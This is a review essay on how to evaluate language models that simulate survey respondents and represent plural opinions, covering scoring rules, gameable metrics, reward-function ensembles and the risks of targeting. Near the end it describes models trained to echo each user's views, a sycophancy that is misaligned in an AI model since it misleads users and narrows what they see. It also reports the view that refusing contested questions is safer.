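Many studies use easier baselines than the overall shares. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), for example, compares models given personas to the same models without personas and to random guessing. If 90% of people agree on something, a model with a Brier score of 0.15 scores much better than an equal split (0.25) but worse than the overall shares (0.09). A model without personas can be even easier to beat, since it may give the same unpopular answer for everyone.

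The overall shares must also be calculated separately for each question, or a model gets credit for predicting differences between questions rather than between people. If 90% of people say yes to a second question, a model that forecasts the correct overall share for everyone on each question scores 0.17, which is 19% better than forecasting the average share, 70%, on both.

#### Propriety

Waghmare and Ziegel prove that only strictly proper scores always pass this test.

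Distance within groups is a borderline case. If the evaluator knows a group's true shares, only the correct forecast has a distance of zero. But total variation distance doesn't correspond to any proper score, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, and this matters when groups are very small. Suppose true support for a policy is 80% and the survey includes three people from the group. There is a 51% chance that all three support the policy. A forecast of 80% misses the observed share by 0.205 on average, while a stereotyped forecast of 100% misses it by 0.200 and so scores better. Groups this small are common when a survey divides people by several attributes at once.

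Squaring the distance solves this. With n people in the group, true support q and forecast p, the expected squared gap is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n.

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the true share is best for a group of any size.

### Correlation matrices and coverage

Metrics for combinations of answers need the same tests. *Correlation-matrix error* measures how far the correlations among simulated people's answers are from those among real people's answers. Swapping complete sets of answers between personas doesn't change this error, so it doesn't measure whether the right people hold each combination of views.

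A model can also improve this metric by giving some answers at random. Suppose a simulation has the right overall shares for each question, but two opinions have a correlation of 0.8 in the simulation and 0.4 in real people. Replacing 29% of the simulated answers with random draws from those shares keeps the shares the same and lowers the correlation to 0.8 × 0.71² = 0.4, so both are now right. But if each simulated person originally gave the same answers every time the survey was repeated, their first and second answers would now have a correlation of only 0.5.

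*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three real models on three US surveys and found that they behaved much like the exaggerating model. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in their answers as in real people's, and their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated.

They then tried the usual remedies, such as a higher temperature, longer backstories and instructions to avoid following the party line. They also developed their own method, which gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of priorities among six values, and lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. Less engaged personas disagree with their party more often. The table shows results for Qwen3.8-27B on a survey that most participants took again ten days later. Consistency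 is the correlation between a persona's first and second answers, relative to the same correlation for real people.

| | Correlation-matrix error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual remedies | 1.46–1.87 | 33–59% |
| Usual remedies, adjusted for consistency | 2.24–2.54 | About human level |
| Lasting individual differences | 1.68 | 95% |
| *Two samples of real people* | 1.10 | |

The new method is no better than the usual remedies on correlation error alone. It does better only when the evaluator also checks whether simulated people keep their opinions. Consistency alone isn't enough either, because a model that always gives the same answers for each persona would be perfectly consistent. Bang and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal levels of consistency, and theirs had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey.

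The respondent coverage gap has a different loophole. Experiments by Kumagae and Kaneko showed that a model can improve its result just by simulating more people.

Some coverage measures don't involve real people. *Persona Generators* (2026) places personas in a space of possible characteristics, picks 10,000 random points in it, and counts the share that lie close to at least one persona. This favours an even spread, with as many personas holding rare views as common ones. The measure is reasonable for a tool meant to produce varied personas, but it doesn't measure how many real people resemble them.

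### Six methods on three kinds of fidelity

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a method's ranking can depend on the metric. It uses a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. A person's *discernment* is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

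The study gave each method a pilot sample of 74 people, or 5% of the total, and tested it on the other 1,392. The prompts described a person's demographics, ways of thinking and exposure to COVID-19 news. Some also included five examples from the pilot. The model rated either all 36 claims in one reply or one claim at a time. Two other methods fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pilot. One wrote its ratings as text, and the other used an added component to choose directly among the possible ratings.

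Choi and colleagues measured three kinds of fidelity.

- *Marginal fidelity* is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of discernment.
- *Structural fidelity* concerns the correlations between discernment and 12 personal characteristics, such as age or trust in intuition. It compares the simulated correlations with the real ones, using a concordance coefficient that is 1 only if they are identical.
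- *Individual fidelity* is the correlation between each person's simulated and real discernment, reported together with the average error.

| | Marginal (lower is better) | Structural | Individual correlation | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Prompt with examples, all at once | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
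| Prompt with examples, one at a time | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, written ratings | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned, direct choice | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The prompt that included examples and asked for all the ratings at once ranked second on matching the distribution but last on structure, and it predicted individuals poorly. The prompt that asked for one rating at a time without examples ranked fourth on the distribution but second on both structure and individual correlation. A researcher who looked only at the distribution would have chosen the wrong prompt for identifying who is vulnerable to misinformation.

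The fine-tuned model that chose ratings directly was best on three of the four measures. Only its lead on the distribution was clear, because its margins of error on the other two overlapped with those of the best prompt. Its correlation of 0.37 means it accounted for about 14% of the variation in discernment between people. Each fine-tuned version was trained only once, so the large gap between them may be partly luck.

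The study doesn't report the error from predicting average discernment for everyone. Without that baseline, it isn't clear whether forecasts with an average error of 0.58 contain any information about individuals.

#### Results within political groups

| | People | Structural | Individual correlation | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
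| Independents | 812 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

The best fine-tuned model had the same average error for conservatives as for everyone, but its correlation was less than half as high for conservatives. Judged by average error alone, it would seem to work equally well for them. The conservative sample is small, and the margin of error on its structural result runs from 0.00 to 0.65, so the difference is only suggestive.

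The correlation is lower within each of the three political groups than in the sample as a whole, so part of the overall 0.37 probably came from predicting differences between the groups rather than between people within them.

#### Corrections to the totals

Choi and colleagues also used the pilot to correct each prompt's average ratings. Real people gave the false claims an average of 2.04 out of 4. The correction moved the least accurate prompt closer to that average, from 1.77 to 2.12, but it moved the other three further away, from between 2.01 and 2.06 to 2.11 or 2.12. The method produces one number per claim, so it can't improve predictions about individuals.

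Structural fidelity gets worse when an evaluator shuffles the simulated people, because their discernment is no longer paired with the right age or news habits. Unlike ordinary correlation, the concordance coefficient also penalises exaggeration. It is a sensible choice for comparing two sets of correlations, but not for comparing forecasts with individual answers. In the survey of urban and rural residents, the exaggerating model would score 0.60 and the correct model only 0.53.

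### Numbers to report together

*RADIUS* (2026) combines several measures of how well simulated surveys match a population, including whether the model's top answer is also the public's. But no combination of measures can distinguish the four models if every measure uses only overall answer shares.

Five results cover most of what an evaluator needs to know.

| Result | Compare it with | How to game it |
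|---|---|---|
| Distance between overall shares | Two halves of the real sample | Estimate the totals and ignore the personas |
| Brier score for individual answers | Overall shares for each question | Choose questions that the persona almost answers |
| Resolution and calibration error | The same after shuffling | Use very narrow bins, or recalibrate on the test answers |
| Forecast differences between groups, divided by the real ones | 1, with a count of reversed differences | Answer from the group label alone |
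| Brier score for pairs of answers | Answers drawn independently | Choose the pairs after seeing the results |

The second and fourth results are enough to identify all four models. Compared with forecasting the overall shares, the Brier score is the same for the average model, 36% better for the correct model, 108% worse for the reversed model and 20% better for the exaggerating model. In the same order, the forecast difference between urban and rural residents is 0, 1, −1 and 1.67 times the real one.

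The fifth result is needed only if the model simulates several answers from the same person. A Brier score for pairs treats each combination of two answers as a separate option, so answering at random can't improve that score the way it improves correlation-matrix error.

Most ways to game these results involve choosing favorable questions or using the test answers. An evaluator can prevent many of them by choosing the questions, groups, bins and baselines in advance and keeping the test answers from the developer. The choice of questions has a large effect. Wang and colleagues found that the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. A regression using the same information reproduced 92% of the differences in circumstances and 77% of those in attitudes. A benchmark with many questions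 about money would therefore make the models look much better at representing opinion than they are.

The average error in group differences can improve while some of those differences get worse. In the same study, adding demographic profiles brought Llama 3.1 8B's group differences 1.9 percentage points closer to the real ones on average, but the model got the direction of 104 more differences wrong. Averaging the ratio of the model's differences to the real ones has a similar weakness, since a model that doubles half of the differences and removes the other half has an average ratio of 1. Publishing the ratio for each attribute is better than publishing a single average.

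Detecting a model that answers from the label alone requires an experiment, such as the profile swap by Wang and colleagues. After the swap, the median model's answers still reproduced 36% of the real differences on the Pew survey when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but 12% when grouped by who the people really were. The regression reproduced 27% under the latter grouping, so people's earlier answers contained more information about these differences than the models used.

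## Whether a pluralistic model should know who believes what

The case for a model that knows who believes what rests on three claims. The population a model represents can change, it can't serve a minority without knowing that minority's views, and it may get new questions wrong if it only matches the current distribution of opinions. The third claim is empirical, and the evidence on it is mixed.

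### When the population changes

Suppose the urban share of the surveyed population rises from 50% to 70%, while support for the policy stays at 80% among urban residents and 20% among rural ones. Overall support becomes 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

| Model | Forecast when 50% are urban | Forecast when 70% are urban |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Correct | 50% | 62% |
| Reversed | 50% | 38% |
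| Exaggerating | 50% | 70% |

The average model is now 12 points too low, and the reversed model's forecast has moved in the wrong direction.

The same problem arises whenever the people in a forecast differ from the people in the survey, such as when turnout is unusually high in cities. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) covers a related case where researchers know people's demographics but not their answers to the latest question. A language model predicts each person's answer, and researchers average the predictions to estimate the overall result.

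The 62% is right only if support within each group stays the same. If 20 of the 50 rural residents move to the city and keep their opinions, urban support falls to about 63% and overall support is still 50%. The average model then gives the right total, and the correct model overestimates it.

Many uses also need only the totals, and a new poll can update those without information about groups. Opinions also change. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that their survey dates from 2019 but their models learned from text up to 2024 or 2025, so it is unclear which period's opinions the models reproduce. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) tested three models on US attitudes that shifted between 2016 and 2022. The models followed the changes on marijuana and homosexuality well but not the change in trust. Knowing each group's views is most useful when group sizes have changed,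 views within groups probably haven't, and a new poll isn't available.

### Serving people in a minority

If 10% of people hold one view and 90% hold another, a distributionally pluralistic chatbot gives the minority an answer that matches their view only 10% of the time, while the majority get a matching answer 90% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani note that calibrating a model to a population doesn't guarantee that it will respond appropriately to any particular user.

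A model can often serve a minority without knowing who belongs to it. An Overton-pluralistic answer includes the minority's view alongside the others, so the model has to know that the view exists and how to state it fairly. It also needs to know who holds the view when it must stand in for particular people, such as harassed users on a moderation jury.

Researchers usually represent people by age, sex or education, but these traits are weak predictors of opinion. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which individual raters often differed more than demographic groups did. According to *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), persona prompts often fail for the groups they are meant to represent. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes.

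How a model learns someone's group also matters. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a person's group, such as a name or an explicit statement, across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues had broadly similar effects, but the differences were large enough to change conclusions about bias.

These problems are less serious when the target is a group's average. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that this average is much easier to estimate than the full range of judgments within the group, which a model needs to simulate individuals. Researchers can also use a sample of human ratings to correct the model's group estimates, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* does.

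For individuals, the best approach is to use their own stated views. Past ratings, and value profiles written from them, usually predicted people's judgments better than demographics did. Wu and Bodhwani add that recorded judgments let a model treat two groups alike when they answer alike, whereas a group label can lead it to invent a difference. Stated views are also incomplete, because people can't choose an option that nobody offered them.

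### Getting new questions right

Information about people could help a model predict the answers to a new question, provided their views on it are related to what the model already knows about them.

Özkan found that a model could closely match an election result without accurately simulating individual voters. When the model estimated the result of a past Turkish election directly, its vote shares were a total variation distance of 0.051 from the official result, closer than survey respondents' own reports of how they voted (0.095). Özkan attributes the match to memory, because the election took place before the model's training data ended. Simulating voters one at a time from their values gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote instead of 42.6%. Supporters of two ideologically different parties had given similar answers about values, so the personas couldn't separate them.

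In a second test, Özkan built personas from people's answers on five values and used them to predict ten other attitudes. These personas reduced the total variation distance between the predicted and actual shares of answers by 0.036 for one model and 0.029 for another, compared with personas that contained only demographics. Relevant facts about people therefore improved the predicted shares on questions that the personas didn't cover.

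*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) predicted Taiwanese respondents' answers to unseen political questions. Language models with no extra training were right 52% of the time, compared with 58% for statistical models trained on the same population. Accuracy varied widely by type of question, from 67% for partisan attitudes to 23% for personal judgments.

The main evidence on the other side is that Jo's small model, which never saw a description of a person, improved even on topics left out of its training. Jo thinks this is probably because the topics overlap. Some questions about religion, for example, also concern politics or gender. A completely unfamiliar topic would be a harder test.

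So a model can generalise to some extent without knowing who believes what. To find out whether that knowledge helps, researchers could run a comparison that none of these experiments made, between two models that match the overall distribution of answers equally well on old questions. Only one of the models would also match each group's answers, and the test would be how well each matches the overall distribution on new questions.

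### Pairwise calibration

Developers can also match the spread of people's preferences during training without knowing who holds them. Alignment training often teaches a model to produce answers that get high scores from a *reward function*. A single reward function ranks the answers in one order, so it can't represent people who rank them differently. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with an *ensemble* of several weighted reward functions.

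For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, let p* be the share of people who prefer y₁. The ensemble's version of that share is

p̂ = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂)],

where r_j is a reward function, α_j is its weight, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, reward functions with 60% of the weight should prefer it too. The ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of answers is at most ε. Training requires only the split of votes on each pair, with no information about the voters.

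The main theorem is that about 1/(4ε) reward functions are enough, however many people there are. To prove it, choose k people at random and give each one's true reward function a weight of 1/k. On any pair of answers, the ensemble is then a poll of k people, with an expected squared error of

p*(1 − p*)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

The average error over all pairs has the same limit, so at least one choice of k people must achieve it. With 25 reward functions, ε is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. ∎

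The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but not how to find it, because nobody observes people's true reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find one unless P = NP.

They also show that removing reward functions with extreme views reduces calibration only slightly, but doing so could exclude a real minority. Suppose 10% of people always take the opposite side from the other 90%. The minority's reward function disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, and the majority's does so 10% of the time, so the minority's function could count as an outlier. Removing it would cause an error of only 0.1² = 0.01.

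#### The experiments

Halpern and colleagues train one reward function at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. They tested ensembles of up to eight reward functions, based on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets of 3,217 to 263,256 answer pairs each. On prompts not used in training, two to four reward functions were enough to beat the best possible result for a single one, and the gains levelled off at around six.

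That benchmark is easy to beat when people are closely divided. If a share m of people prefer the more popular answer, a single reward function has an error of at least (1 − m)², while predicting a 50–50 split has an error of (m − ½)². The first expression minus the second is 0.75 − m, so predicting a 50–50 split for every pair beats the benchmark on any dataset where m averages below 75%. The average was 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2, so two reward functions that always disagreed with each other would beat the benchmark on both, even if they contained no information about people's preferences. The results are more informative for PersonalLLM (76%), whose votes came from models, and for a set of human-rated Reddit summaries (84%).

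The trained reward functions ranked answers differently. On MultiPref, the correlations between their rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69. But different rankings don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people.

#### What the reward functions recover

Many different populations can produce the same pairwise votes. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. An ensemble built for either population is therefore perfectly calibrated for both, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second.

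Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this and aim for any ensemble that fits the votes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. Even with those rankings, a developer would know which types exist but not which one a new user belongs to. Halpern and colleagues propose choosing a reward function for a particular user by matching it to a preference the user has declared.

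### What a split vote can mean

Vote shares also don't show whether people have lasting disagreements. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three populations that each split 50–50 when they have to choose between two answers.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person votes differently the second time | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
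| Everyone's preference changes at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each case needs a different response. A developer could average out the random changes, personalise answers for people with lasting preferences, and have the model ask for more information when nobody has a preference. A pairwise-calibrated ensemble would treat all three populations the same way.

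Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous votes can distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice measures lasting disagreement, because that disagreement equals twice the gap between the first two columns. Offering "no preference" as an answer shows how many people have none. Both methods are needed to tell all three populations apart. The developer must be able to link a person's two votes but doesn't need to know anything else about that person.

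The experiments used only simulated data. The proof assumes that a person's second vote doesn't depend on the first, which is false if people remember how they voted.

### Predicting a view, revealing it and acting on it

A model that predicts people's opinions from their personal details can expose views they never chose to share. It can also help a campaign decide whom to target and what to tell them. Özkan warns that even group-level forecasts can serve political or commercial manipulation, and the licence for the study's materials excludes individual targeting and voter profiling.

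These dangers depend on what people do with a prediction. A pollster can use a model's forecast that 80% of urban residents support a policy to estimate total support. Telling someone that a named resident probably supports the policy is a separate decision, and so is changing what a chatbot tells that resident. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

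The distinction is hard to enforce once anyone can download a model with the ability. Keeping information about people outside the model, in survey records or in what users choose to type, gives developers and users more control over it.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, argue that a model's knowledge of its user can protect people from manipulation. They study a market in which every AI provider has its own interests, like a drug company whose chatbot favours its products. If the providers' biases differ enough to balance out for each user, competition between personalised models gives every user results close to those from a fully aligned model with the information that all providers share. But when each provider must offer everyone the same model, the market can settle into a state where no model gives useful information.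 A provider may withhold a fact from everyone because it dislikes how some users would act on it.

The theorem assumes that users know how each available model behaves and choose the best one for them. Someone who knows that a chatbot's advice is slanted can take that into account. Targeted persuasion is most dangerous to people who don't know the advice is slanted, so the theorem offers little reassurance about it.

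#### Narrowing what people see

Personalised answers can also trap people in an echo chamber. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the number of reward functions small. They think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer on highly contested issues than an answer that reflects the views of the population or the user.

Withholding personal details from a model doesn't stop it from echoing its users. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that alignment training teaches models to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a model can represent many views across a population and still repeat each user's view. Giving the model a user's stated views avoids having to guess them from demographics but could make the echoing worse.

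A chatbot can instead base its explanation on what a user says, while still presenting the other side. For example, if a user opposes car-free streets because of a disability, the chatbot could discuss exemptions and also give the strongest arguments for the policy. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing whether users can find alternative views and correct a model's mistaken assumptions about them. Comparisons with survey answers can't show this.

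### Matching the target to the use

Wu and Bodhwani argue that pluralistic systems don't all need the same goal. An opinion forecast should weight groups by their share of the population. A tool for public debate may be designed to give neglected arguments more space, and a policy aimed at fairness may prioritize the worst-served group. The table applies this approach to several uses.

| Use | Target | What the model needs to know |
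|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a vote in a stable electorate | Overall answer shares | No group or individual views |
| Forecasting a vote after turnout changes | Answer shares within groups | Each group's views and its new size |
| Producing varied stories or images | Outputs in proportion to people's preferences | No group or individual views |
| Advising on a contested question | The range of reasonable views | Which views people hold, but not who holds them |
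| Helping one person write | That person's chosen perspective | What the person has stated |
| Moderating posts with a simulated jury | Each juror's ratings | How those people judge similar posts |
| Simulating survey respondents | Combinations of answers | Which views go together |

The target also affects which model to use. Grief-Albert and colleagues recommend base models for generating individuals' answers and models with further training for estimating the share of people who give each answer.

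Evaluating a model's advice on contested questions requires two measures. *Coverage* is the share of people's views that the model presents, and *validity* is the share of the presented views that people hold. If people hold three views and a model presents four, two of which match, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but this would lower its validity.

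Covering the range of views is the least studied of the three goals. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that specified both a pluralistic goal and the people who serve as the reference, with 38 combinations of the two. Of these, 18 concerned matching the distribution of answers, 16 steering a model to a perspective, and four covering the range of views. All four used a general population as the reference, so none tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or minority considers reasonable.
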